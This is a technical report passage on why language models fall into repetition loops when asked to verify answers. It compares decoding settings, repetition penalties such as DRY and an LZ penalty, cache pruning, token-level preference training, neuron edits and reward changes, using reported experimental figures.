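The effect of decoding settings depends on the model. Chen and Wang compared the developers' recommended settings with temperature 1 and no truncation, on prompts for structured text. With temperature 1 and no truncation, Llama-3.1-8B stopped looping to the token limit, but the share of requested items it produced fell from 66% to 47%. Qwen3-4B's share rose from 34% to 40% because fewer of its responses got stuck in loops.

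The model card, a developer's documentation page for a model, usually recommends a temperature. *Lempel-Ziv Penalty* (Ginart, Kodali and colleagues, 2025) gives 0.5 to 0.7 as the usual minimum for DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B. Chen and Wang used the developers' settings for Qwen3: temperature 0.6, top-p 0.95 and top-k 20 (the sampler considers only the 20 most probable tokens). These values are for 2025 models and may not suit newer ones, so it is worth checking the card for the exact model in use. Loops can still occur at the recommended settings, as they did with the structured prompts, and turning off top-p without raising the temperature helped only a little.

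### Penalties on single tokens

The three common kinds of repetition penalty differ in how much they lower the score of a token that has already appeared. In the table, u is the token's original score and c ≥ 1 is the number of times it has appeared.

| Penalty | New score | Largest reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Presence | u − β | β |
| Frequency | u − αc | Grows with c |
| Multiplicative | u/r if u is positive, u × r if u is negative | Depends on u |

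Many programs call the multiplicative version simply "repetition penalty". Its strength depends on the absolute size of the model's scores, even though adding 10 to every score would leave the probabilities unchanged without the penalty. With r = 1.3, a token with a score of 20 loses 4.6, while a token with a score of 5 loses only 1.2. The same setting can therefore be much more severe in one model than in another.

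A penalty with a fixed maximum cannot guarantee a way out of a loop. Under top-p sampling, a position locks when the repeating token's probability q reaches p. A penalty of at most D lowers that token's log-odds by at most D, so the position is still certain to lock if

ln(q/(1 − q)) ≥ ln(p/(1 − p)) + D.

With p = 0.9 and D = 2, the right-hand side is 2.20 + 2 = 4.20, which corresponds to q = 0.985. The penalty only raises the locking threshold, in this case from 0.9 to 0.985. A penalty of 1 raises it to 0.961, and a penalty of 3 to 0.9945. The probabilities of repeating tokens often rise above these thresholds. In ten of the eleven models that Chen and Wang tested, a presence penalty of 1 left 77% to 100% of the repeated units locked at every position through the last ten copies.

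A frequency penalty can in principle let the model leave any loop, because it grows with every copy of the repeating token. Suppose the log-odds of that token against all unused tokens together are 10. With a penalty of α = 0.1 per copy and top-p at 0.9, sampling can pick another token once the log-odds fall to about 2.2 (a probability of 0.9), which takes about (10 − 2.2)/0.1 = 78 copies.

This works only if the program counts over the whole text, but llama.cpp counts over only the last 64 tokens by default. If a copy is 20 tokens long, as in the 408 example, a token that appears once per copy can occur at most four times in that window, so the penalty never exceeds 0.4. Chen and Wang found that a frequency penalty of 0.5 left 56% to 99% of units locked in the same ten models when it counted over a window, and none when it counted over the whole text.

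Counting over the whole text causes a different problem in long responses, because commas, spaces and words like "the" also accumulate penalties. With α = 0.3, a comma that has appeared 300 times loses 90 points, which effectively bans it. When Ginart and colleagues used this value with QwQ-32B at temperature zero, the model repeated one token until its penalty grew too large, then picked another and repeated that. In Chen and Wang's tests with Llama-3.1-8B, even α = 0.1 reduced the share of requested items that the model produced from 66% to 43%, although it cut the number of loops that reached the limit from 54 to 7.

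Bounded penalties are still useful because many loops never reach the point where they lock. In another set of 500 responses from Qwen3-4B, a presence penalty of 1 reduced loops from 78 to 44, and a multiplicative penalty of 1.1 reduced them to 24. When Chen and Wang applied the multiplicative penalty over 4,096 tokens to the structured prompts, loops that reached the limit fell from 59 to 22 in Qwen3-4B and from 54 to 4 in Llama-3.1-8B, out of 360 responses each. Qwen3-4B also produced 53% of the requested items, up from 34%. A mild multiplicative penalty is therefore a reasonable second step.

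### When a penalty makes things worse

Stronger multiplicative penalties can break code and cause the endless output they are meant to prevent. Lazaridis and colleagues asked Gemma 4 E4B for a long Rust program 30 times, each with a different seed. Without a penalty, all 30 responses ended on their own. With a penalty of 1.30, 22 of them ran to the 4,096-token limit, and at least 20 of those contained invented commands or other broken code. For example, the model wrote "writable!", which does not exist, apparently because the penalty had lowered the score of the real command, "writeln!", after its first use.

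A penalty of 1.15 did no visible damage on this prompt, and the 31B model wrote clean code even at 1.30. This was only one prompt, so 1.15 may not be safe on others. At 1.30, the penalty also damaged ordinary English, changing "I cannot help with that" to "I cannot help with thus".

Checks are vulnerable to this kind of damage because they have to restate things. Suppose a model has just recalculated 17 × 24 and gives 408 a probability of 95% and 406 the other 5%. If 408 is already in the text and 406 is not, a presence penalty of 2 divides the odds of 408 by e², or about 7.4. They fall from 19 to 2.6, and the model now writes 406 in 28% of cases. The penalty may end the loop by making the model contradict a correct answer. (This assumes that each number is a single token. In a model that writes one digit at a time, the penalty would affect individual digits.)

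A penalty can also turn exact repetition into endless rewording. Lazaridis and colleagues gave the two larger Gemma 4 models three difficult list prompts, with a limit of 4,000 or 8,000 tokens per response. The table shows the outcomes of 48 responses from each unedited model.

| Model and penalty | Ended by itself | Verbatim loop to the limit | List stuck on one entry | Endless self-correction |
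|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26B, none | 14 | 17 | 0 | 17 |
| 26B, 1.15 | 29 | 12 | 1 | 6 |
| 31B, none | 16 | 24 | 2 | 6 |
| 31B, 1.15 | 18 | 4 | 9 | 17 |

In the 26B model, the penalty doubled the number of responses that ended. In the 31B model, it removed most of the verbatim loops, but only two more responses ended by themselves. Counting only verbatim loops would therefore overstate how well the penalty worked on the 31B model.

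### DRY and the line "Answer: 42"

DRY, short for "Don't Repeat Yourself", penalises the continuation of a repeated sequence instead of every token that has appeared before. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann proposed it in 2024, and llama.cpp and two similar programs, ExLlamaV2 and text-generation-webui, include it. At each step, the sampler does the following:

1. It takes the most recent tokens and looks for earlier places where the same tokens occur in the same order.
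2. It notes which token came next at each of those places.
3. For each such token, it finds the longest match, m tokens long.
4. If m is at least a, it subtracts λ × b^(m − a) from that token's score.

The default values in llama.cpp are λ = 0.8, b = 1.75 and a = 2. Suppose the model has written "Let me verify. 17 × 24 = 408. The answer is 408." once and begins again with "Let me". The last two tokens match the earlier copy, so "verify" loses 0.8 points. If the model writes it anyway, the next token in the copy loses 1.4. After seven matching tokens the penalty is 13, and after ten it is 70. The model will probably leave the loop before it finishes the second copy.

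*Don't Repeat Yourself* reports that DRY cut the share of tokens that extended a repeated sequence of at least four tokens from 12.4% to 6.5%. The multiplicative penalty cut it to 8.3%, the frequency penalty to 9.7% and the presence penalty to 11.2%. This measure also counts responses that reuse a phrase and then end, so the figures are not loop rates. When human judges compared DRY with a multiplicative penalty of 1.15, they preferred DRY's formatting in 64% of comparisons and the penalty's in 8%.

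DRY relies on sequence breakers to preserve formatting. By default, these are tokens that contain a newline, a colon, a quotation mark or an asterisk. Matches cannot extend across a breaker, and DRY never penalises the breakers themselves, so a model can reuse the labels in a dialogue or the layout of a table. When the researchers removed the breakers, DRY penalised structural tokens more than 23 times as often.

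The breakers also stop DRY from penalising some loops. Suppose a model repeats the line "Answer: 42", with the tokens "Answer", the colon, "42" and the newline. The colon and the newline are breakers, so the match has length zero right after them and one token elsewhere. DRY needs a match of at least two tokens, so it applies no penalty however many times the line repeats. If the tokeniser splits "42" into a space and two digits, the final digit can lose 0.8 points, but never more.

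If the longest stretch without a breaker has g tokens, the penalty cannot exceed λ × b^(g − 1 − a). Chen and Wang tested this limit by inserting a colon after every g tokens of ordinary sentences. They counted how many of the repeated texts that locked under top-p still locked with DRY.

| Tokens between colons | Largest DRY penalty | Still locked |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 387 of 387 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 392 of 398 |
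| 4 | 1.4 | 385 of 410 |
| 6 | 4.3 | 249 of 407 |
| 8 | 13.1 | 1 of 415 |

When the inserted characters were semicolons, which are not breakers, DRY ended the loop in every text. The pattern also held for loops that models started on their own. All 199 loops that occurred across six models with DRY on had at most seven tokens between breakers.

A request to verify can easily produce a checklist with lines like "Step 2: correct". Such a checklist has a colon or a newline every few tokens, so DRY does little if the model gets stuck on one of its lines. DRY works better on running prose.

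Removing the breakers eliminates these loops but damages structured output. In Chen and Wang's tests, the share of valid JSON (a common data format) fell from 31% to 18% in Qwen3-4B and from 27% to 11% in Llama-3.1-8B. This may not matter when the check is written as plain text.

### Counting the copies

Chen and Wang's solution is to count how often each candidate token has already followed the 24 most recent tokens. Their sampler looks back over 4,096 tokens and ignores breakers. If the count c is at least two, the sampler subtracts 0.8 × 3^(c − 2) from the candidate's score. Users can apply this rule alone or add it to DRY, in which case the larger of the two penalties applies.

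Each copy of "Answer: 42" has four tokens, so six copies make up the 24 matching tokens, and the count after n copies is n − 6. The penalty starts at 0.8 after eight copies and triples with each further copy, reaching 21.6 after eleven and 64.8 after twelve. In Chen and Wang's measurements, the largest penalty any position needed to unlock was 37.6, so this loop should unlock after about 12 copies, or 48 tokens. The rule also applies to colons and newlines, so the model can leave the loop at any of the four tokens.

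The next table gives results for 1,800 structured responses from five models. The figures for the default settings are the sums of each model's results.

| Sampler | Responses with a loop | Loops that reached the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended settings | 348 | 319 |
| With DRY | 167 | 150 |
| With DRY and the count | 34 | 0 |
| With the count alone | 92 | 1 |

When the count was used alone, loops still started, but nearly all of them ended. When Chen and Wang added the count to DRY, a few loops changed from verbatim to near-identical repetition. The share of responses that had no verbatim loop but in which more than half the lines were nearly identical to earlier ones rose from 8.9% to 12.2% in Qwen3-4B, and from 17.8% to 19.7% in Llama-3.1-8B. The total share of repetitive responses still fell, to 14.4% in Qwen3-4B and 21.4% in Llama-3.1-8B.

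The count alone is better for checking calculations because DRY makes models worse at mathematics. The table shows accuracy with the recommended settings and the percentage-point change under each penalty.

| Model and test | Recommended settings | Change with DRY | Change with the count alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K | 94.4% | −2.5 | −0.6 |
| Qwen3-4B, MATH-500 | 83.0% | −14.2 | +0.2 |
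| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 83.4% | −5.1 | −0.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH-500 | 50.2% | −11.4 | −1.0 |

The changes with the count alone are small enough to be chance. DRY does more harm because it starts to penalise a repeated sequence at its third token, and a derivation has to repeat the same expressions many times. In one case, Qwen3-4B correctly derived (a + 5)(b + 2) but gave (a + 5)(a + 2) as its final answer. On MATH-500, this model ran out of tokens on 58 of the 85 problems it lost under DRY. As with the Rust program, the penalty had made some responses longer.

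*Don't Repeat Yourself* found almost no loss in accuracy, with Llama-3-70B scoring 92.1% on GSM8K without DRY and 92.0% with it. But Llama-3-70B is much larger than Qwen3-4B, GSM8K is easier than MATH-500, and DRY looked back over only 1,024 tokens. Chen and Wang also tested this shorter range, and Qwen3-4B still scored 9.2 points below its normal result on MATH-500. Larger models may lose less accuracy with DRY, but anyone using it for mathematics should measure accuracy with and without it.

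DRY also interferes with exact copying. When Chen and Wang asked models to repeat a given text several times, DRY reduced the success rate from over 90% to about 10%. In some tasks, the models put extra spaces into later copies, which broke the match and avoided the penalty. A verification prompt that asks for exact quotations from a document could have the same problem. With the count alone, the models recovered about half of the copying ability they had lost.

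Chen and Wang added the count to llama.cpp with their own patch, so an ordinary installation may not include it. For long lists, using DRY and the count together may be worth the drawbacks, because DRY pushes the model towards new entries. Four of the five models produced a smaller share of the requested items with the count alone than with DRY, by 4.2 to 6.5 percentage points.

### Compression and the attention cache

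Ginart and colleagues' LZ penalty borrows from programs such as gzip, which compress files by replacing a repeated passage with a pointer to its earlier copy. The sampler calculates how many bits each possible next token would add to the compressed text, multiplies that number by 0.15, and adds the result to the token's score.

A token gains about 2.6 points if it has not appeared in the last 512 tokens, and about 1.0 if it last appeared 100 tokens ago and does not continue a repeated passage. A token that continues a long repeated passage loses up to 0.15. Old occurrences gradually stop mattering, so common words don't accumulate penalties as they would under a frequency penalty.

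Ginart and colleagues tested the LZ penalty on QwQ-32B and R1-distilled Qwen 14B, using AIME and GPQA questions and a limit of 24,000 tokens. Even under greedy decoding, the penalty cut repetition to almost zero without lowering accuracy. With the multiplicative penalty, up to about 4% of responses still looped at low temperatures. The LZ penalty slowed token generation by only 0.03% to 0.55%.

This penalty is also bounded, because it can change the difference between two tokens' scores by at most about 2.7 points. Under greedy decoding, it can't displace a repeating token with a probability above about 94%, even if a single unused token has all the rest. It probably works by diverting the model before a loop becomes established. It looks back only about 500 tokens, so it would not recognise a repeated 1,600-token analysis.

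LoopGuard, a program by Xu and colleagues, can break a well-established loop by deleting the repeated copies from the model's attention cache. It monitors the last 256 tokens for three signs of a loop: few different tokens, text that compresses very well, and a run of tokens the model was almost certain about. If at least two of these signs are present and the repetition persists, LoopGuard cuts the cache to at most 1,024 tokens. It keeps the first 32 tokens, an evenly spaced sample of the older text, and some recent text from outside the loop.

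On prompts designed to cause loops, two small models looped in 1.3% to 2.7% of responses with LoopGuard and in 93.5% to 100% with the other ways of managing the cache. LoopGuard usually stepped in three to five times per response. Timing mattered, because a version that pruned the cache constantly still produced loops in 79.8% of cases.

LoopGuard is a last resort for checking answers, because the context it cuts from the cache may include the draft, part of the question or a result needed for the check. Losing context is not always harmful, since Xu and colleagues found that LoopGuard scored slightly better than the full cache on a test of questions about long documents (53.6 compared with 50.5). But they tested loops only in models with 1 to 2 billion parameters, and they warn that LoopGuard may miss loops in which the meaning repeats but the words change.

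### An order for trying the settings

The table lists the settings in a sensible order to try when a model loops while checking an answer. It is best to change one setting at a time and record how many responses end, how many are correct and how many loop.

| Setting | Measured benefit | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature at the recommended value | Less looping in all nine reasoning models tested | More slips, and responses may still be long |
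| Multiplicative penalty of 1.05 to 1.1 over a few thousand tokens | At 1.1, loops to the limit fell from 59 to 22 and from 54 to 4 | Higher values can corrupt code and wording |
| Count alone | Loops to the limit fell from 319 to 1 in 1,800 responses | Needs modified software, and hinders exact copying |
| DRY, with the count if available | Loops to the limit fell to 150, or to 0 with the count | 2.5 to 14.2 points of accuracy in mathematics |
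| LZ penalty | Almost no loops under greedy decoding in two models | Needs special software, and has a short range |
| LoopGuard | Loop rates fell from at least 93.5% to at most 2.7% | Deletes context, and tested only on very small models |

The benefits of these decoding settings may be larger or smaller for loops that follow a request to verify an answer. Repetition penalties are much better at stopping exact repetition than at stopping a model from returning to the same doubt in new words.

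Some services let users set only the maximum number of tokens. A lower limit doesn't help the model leave a loop, but it reduces what the user pays for one. The check should then be a separate request, so that reaching the limit cuts off only the check and leaves the answer complete, though unverified. For a model that doesn't reason at length first, the one-line verdict on 17 × 24 needs fewer than 50 tokens, so a limit of 300 is ample. A reasoning model needs far more, because its hidden reasoning often counts towards the limit. One practical way to choose the limit is to record the lengths of a few hundred checks that ended by themselves and set it slightly above the longest.

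## Retraining or editing a model that loops

Someone who controls a model's weights can change the probabilities that lead into a loop instead of correcting for them during decoding. This is worth the effort if loops persist at the recommended temperature and with a prompt that tells the model when to stop checking. It is also worthwhile if the penalty that would stop the loops damages other output, as it did with Gemma 4 E4B's Rust code. Switching to another model usually takes less work. Nobody seems to have tested the methods below on loops that follow a request to verify, so their value there is an inference.

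### Training on the token where a loop begins

Final Token Preference Optimization (FTPO), the method in Liquid AI's post, changes the model's choice at the point where it starts to repeat itself. It works as follows:

1. The model answers prompts that tend to cause loops, at a low temperature, until there are about 20,000 training examples.
2. A program looks for a passage that repeats at least four times and spans at least 60 characters. It marks the first token of the first repeat as "rejected". In the 408 example, this is the second "Let".
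3. The program takes the other most probable tokens at that position, removes very short or non-alphanumeric ones, and keeps up to 20 as "chosen" alternatives.
4. It rebalances the examples so that a few common tokens don't dominate them.
5. Training raises the scores of the chosen tokens relative to the rejected one, at that position only.

In the invented probabilities for the 408 example, "Let" had 48% and the end-of-response token 32%. A small shift from "Let" to the end token would make greedy decoding stop, but the post doesn't say whether the end token can be one of the alternatives. If it can't, training would favour tokens like "So", which might break the repetition without ending the response.

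FTPO compares single tokens, whereas ordinary preference training compares two whole continuations. It uses several alternatives to an overused token to avoid replacing it with another overused one. An extra term in the training objective keeps all token scores near their original values, loosely for the chosen and rejected tokens and tightly for the rest of the vocabulary.

The fourth step matters because the tokens that start loops are mostly useful. In an early version of Liquid AI's LFM2.5-2.6B, "the" started 11.4% of the loops, "So" 4.5%, "Alternatively" 3.2%, "Wait" 2.6% and "But" 2.5%. Liquid AI warns that suppressing such tokens too strongly makes reasoning worse. Banning "Wait" would probably also prevent few loops directly, although a loop that starts with "the" may follow a passage full of doubt.

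Liquid AI reports that FTPO cut the loop rate of its own model from 10.2% to 1.4% on hard mathematics and coding prompts. In Qwen3.5-4B, the rate fell from 22.9% to 1% under greedy decoding. The company also reports higher benchmark scores and attributes the gain in its own model entirely to reduced looping. This is plausible because, before training, the model scored lowest at the temperatures where it looped most.

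After training, both models scored best near temperature zero and worse near temperature 1. If this holds for other models, removing the loops would let users lower the temperature again, which should reduce mistakes when a model checks a calculation.

The training takes fairly little compute. Collecting the examples for LFM2.5-2.6B took about an hour on eight GPUs, and training took one to two hours on one GPU. The main danger is training too long, which tended to damage the model and often created new loops, so Liquid AI stops when the chosen tokens beat the rejected one in 35% of the examples. A second round can help, since other tokens may start causing loops after the first.

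### Editing a few neurons

Lazaridis and colleagues edited the weights of the Gemma 4 models without training. Each layer contains thousands of neurons, units that add to the hidden state in a fixed direction when active. An edit can remove, strengthen or reverse a neuron's contribution.

To find candidates, the researchers took a looping response and switched off parts of each layer in turn, to see which parts most affected the probability of the repeating token. They then gave each neuron n in a promising layer the score

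Δ_n = −Σ_p a_n(p) × ∂ log P(t) / ∂a_n(p),

where a_n(p) is the neuron's activity at position p and P(t) is the probability of the repeating token. The derivative measures how much the log-probability changes per unit of activity, so multiplying it by −a_n(p) estimates the effect of switching the neuron off. For example, an activity of 2 and a derivative of 0.3 give −0.6, which means that switching the neuron off would multiply the token's probability by about e^(−0.6), or 0.55. Neurons with negative scores support the loop.

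The 26B model needed a different method because it sends each token through a few of the 128 "experts" in each layer. The researchers looked for experts that the model used much more often inside a loop. The model used three of them for under 6% of tokens before the loop and over 60% during it.

Lazaridis and colleagues used the scores only to find candidates, then chose the final edits by generating complete responses and counting loops. They tested these edits on new seeds and the six new prompts described earlier. The table shows the number of loops in 96 responses per model. For comparison, the last column gives the average for five random edits that made the same kind of change to the same number of other units in the same layers.

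| Gemma 4 model | Edit | Loops before | Loops after | Loops after random edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E2B | One neuron reversed, one strengthened | 6 | 1 | 4.6 |
| E4B | Three neurons switched off | 18 | 2 | 14.6 |
| 26B | Three experts switched off | 9 | 6 | 5.6 |
| 31B | 1,062 neurons switched off | 13 | 3 | 8.6 |
| Total | | 46 | 12 | 33.4 |

Part of the fall from 46 to 12 may have little to do with which neurons were chosen, since the random edits also lowered the total. In the 26B model, the random edits worked about as well as the selected edit. The evidence for the selected neurons is strongest in E4B and in 31B with thinking on, where the selected edit beat all five random ones.

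The researchers also used only six prompts, and all the loops came from four of them. When they allowed for this, they estimated that the loop rate fell by 8.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 1.8 to 18.0. For each model separately, the interval included zero.

Reversing one neuron in E2B removed all 13 loops from the 128 responses used to choose the edit. On new responses, it only lowered the number of loops from six to four, removing five and causing three others. The two-neuron version did better on loops, but with thinking on, the number of responses that ended on their own fell from 44 to 33 out of 48.

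E2B also shows why a neuron's score is not enough to choose an edit. In its loop on the constellations, layers 13 to 15 produced the repeated word, but switching off neurons in layer 15 was worse than doing nothing because the model settled on a different constellation. Switching off a neuron in layer 10 worked, even though this changed the probability of the repeated word by less than 0.0001 at the position tested. Lazaridis and colleagues think that the neuron's small effects add up over hundreds of tokens.

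The rankings were also unstable. When the researchers repeated the analysis on six looping responses from each of E4B and 31B, the layer ranked strongest was never the one they had edited. Even for loops on the same prompt, the lists of the 100 top-ranked neurons overlapped by only about 10% in E4B and 20% in 31B. A high ranking therefore does not show that a neuron causes the loop, and applying this method to another model will probably require testing many edits.

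The edits did little visible damage on other tasks. On three benchmarks not used to choose the edits, scores changed by −3.4 to +4.0 percentage points, and no change was distinguishable from chance. The edited E4B model also wrote the long Rust program 30 times without inventing commands, which makes the edit a better choice than a strong repetition penalty for that task.

### Training and editing compared

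Lazaridis and colleagues also tested FTPO themselves, which provides a check on the developer's account. They compared it with an edit that reversed 100 neurons in Qwen3.5-4B, using the 400 prompts mentioned earlier and a limit of 4,000 tokens.

| Version of Qwen3.5-4B | Loops, their detector | Loops, Liquid AI's detector | Ended by itself | Accuracy on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 74 | 181 | 95 | 88.2% |
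| 100 neurons reversed | 42 | 104 | 166 | 95.2% |
| FTPO, stopped early | 0 | 0 | 189 | 89.8% |
| FTPO, one full pass | 23 | 26 | – | 15.4% |

FTPO removed every detected loop when training stopped early, a better result than the developer's own. But 113 of the 181 responses that originally looped still ran out of tokens. A 1% loop rate in Liquid AI's post therefore doesn't mean that 99% of responses finish.

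The last row confirms the warning about training too long. After a full pass through the examples, the model could hardly do school arithmetic.

FTPO also needs a model that loops often enough to supply examples. With Gemma 4 E4B, the same procedure produced only 2,080 examples, and the trained model looped in 18 of 96 responses, the same number as before training. A small edit may be more practical for a model that loops rarely or only on one kind of request. If a model loops mainly after verification prompts, another option could be to add many such prompts to the set that generates the examples.

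### Self-correction that outlasts the edit

In long responses, the edits to the two larger Gemma 4 models mostly replaced one failure with another. The table compares the earlier results for the unedited models, without a repetition penalty, with those for the edited models. Each row covers 48 responses.

| Model | Ended by itself | Verbatim loop or stuck list | Endless self-correction |
|---|---|---|---|
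| 26B, original | 14 | 17 | 17 |
| 26B, edited | 9 | 10 | 29 |
| 31B, original | 16 | 26 | 6 |
| 31B, edited | 10 | 12 | 26 |

Verbatim loops and stuck lists became much rarer, but fewer responses ended. This fits the explanation that the models lack the facts they are trying to check. The two smaller models did not have this problem, and nearly all their long responses ended.

Adding a repetition penalty of 1.15 to the edited models increased the number of responses that ended, to 32 for 26B and 22 for 31B. With the penalty alone, 29 and 18 responses ended, so the edit added little.

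### Training data that favours untried options

Changing the training data could prevent a model from learning to loop. Pipis and colleagues tested this on the version of their star-graph puzzle in which the model keeps returning to the same arm. In the original training walks, each of the five arms had a probability of 0.2 on every visit to the root. In the new walks, they lowered the probability of an arm already tried by 0.1 and divided that 0.1 among the untried arms.

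After one failed attempt, the tried arm therefore has a probability of 0.1 and each of the others has 0.225. After four failures, the last arm has 0.6. The model's typical error was about 0.05, which is enough to determine its choice among five equally likely arms but too small to make 0.1 look larger than 0.225.

The loops disappeared under greedy decoding. Visits to the most visited arm fell from almost 12 to exactly 1, and accuracy rose from 44% to 100%. The rate at which the most probable choice stayed the same from one visit to the next fell from about 80% to zero.

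This experiment measured loops directly, but only in a small model trained on an artificial puzzle where a failed arm is never worth trying again. In a real check, the right method may fail the first time because of an arithmetic slip, and the model should then repeat it more carefully. Training data for a reasoning model would therefore have to discourage only attempts that repeat the same mistake, which are harder to define than repeats of a failed arm. The change also does not help a model that cannot identify the right step. Pipis and colleagues suggest addressing that problem by adding short hints to the training examples at points that are hard for the student, but they have not tested the idea.

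### Rewards that distinguish useful checks from empty ones

Reinforcement learning can teach a model to check too much. A common method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), has the model write several responses to each problem and gives response i, with reward r_i, the advantage

A_i = (r_i − mean reward) / standard deviation of the rewards.

If two of four responses are correct and score 1 while the others score 0, the correct ones get an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones −1. Every token in a response gets the same advantage, so if a model correctly works out 408 and then confirms it ten times, training reinforces the ten confirmations along with the multiplication.

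In *Dynamic Rollout Editing for Reducing Overthinking in RL-Trained Reasoning Models*, Wei, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model and found that its correct responses repeated their answer more often than its wrong responses to the same problem. As training went on, the model also used more checking words after reaching the correct answer.

Their remedy adds shortened responses to the training group. A program finds the first sentence where the correct answer appears, looks for a safe place to stop from there on, cuts the reasoning there, and has the model write a final answer. If this answer is still correct, the shortened response scores 1, the correct original scores 0, and a wrong response scores −1. The program also excludes the reasoning that both versions share from the original's training loss, so that the original's lower score doesn't discourage the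 steps that led to the answer.

In three Qwen3 models, this method cut thinking tokens by 22% to 28%, while a simple length penalty cut them by only 2% to 6%. Average accuracy rose slightly in two models and fell by one percentage point in the largest. Wei and colleagues measured length and repeated answers but not loops, so it is unclear whether the method makes endless responses rarer or just shortens responses that would have ended anyway.

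Lee, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Know When to Stop*, instead split a response wherever the model states an answer and credit each segment separately. A segment gets positive credit if it leads to a correct answer and negative credit if it leads to a wrong one. Repeated confirmations earn less and less, down to a fixed minimum above zero. For example, if the credit halved each time, the first statement of the answer 408 would earn 1, the second 0.5 and the third 0.25.

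With this method, a 4-billion-parameter model averaged 59.5% on four sets of mathematics problems, compared with 58.1% for the same training without it. Responses were nearly the same length, though the model announced a change of approach 41% less often. The study gives no loop rate, but two of its examples resemble the loops described in this report. One uses the problem about eight-digit numbers on which OpenThinker-3 1.5B looped. The untrained model found the correct answer, 279, several times and kept verifying it until it ran out of tokens, while the trained model checked once and stopped. The authors picked these examples to illustrate the method, so they don't show how often it helps.

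Training for short answers doesn't reliably remove empty checks. *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models* describes a model trained to prefer shorter correct responses. With mild training, the model still gave longer responses to 6% of questions, and many of these contained extra confirmations. When the authors also suppressed improbable uses of "wait" in the responses used for training, the average length for R1-distilled Qwen 1.5B fell by 50.2%. They report that accuracy stayed competitive but give no loop rate.

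*Reflect, Retry, Reward* (Bensal, Jamil and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that trains models on an explicit request to reflect. A model that fails a task is told so, writes a short explanation of what went wrong, and tries again. If the second attempt succeeds, training rewards only the tokens of the explanation. On a number puzzle, this training raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy after a second attempt from 38.0% to 50.3%.

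Bensal and colleagues also say the trained models' reflections were shorter and less repetitive, but they give only one example and don't report average lengths or loops. Their models reflected only on answers that a program had already found to be wrong. A user who types "verify your answer" usually doesn't know whether the answer is wrong, and a model trained this way hasn't been trained to approve a correct answer and stop.

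### The risk to useful checks

Suppressing repeated checks can also remove useful ones. Lazaridis and colleagues switched off the experts in the 26B model that were most active during long self-correction. The late verbatim loops disappeared, but five of eight lists of the original Pokémon now looped, whereas none had before. In most runs, the edited 31B model also no longer checked the constellations alphabetically.

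These edits stay active whether or not a check is useful. The methods that change the reward can use the correct answer to distinguish useful checks from useless ones, which may be why they mostly preserved accuracy. After training by Lee and colleagues, the model wrote phrases such as "can't be right" 13% more often than the comparison model, and accuracy was higher on three of the four problem sets. On the 2025 AIME, however, the phrases became more common but accuracy was lower, at 47.5% compared with 50.3%, so a model that notices more contradictions evidently doesn't always resolve them.

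Benchmark accuracy also doesn't fully measure how well a model checks its answers, because a model that solves a problem at the first attempt has nothing to correct. A more direct test would be to have the model check the same correct and flawed drafts before and after retraining or editing. If the loops disappear but the model also corrects fewer errors, the change has made its checks less useful.
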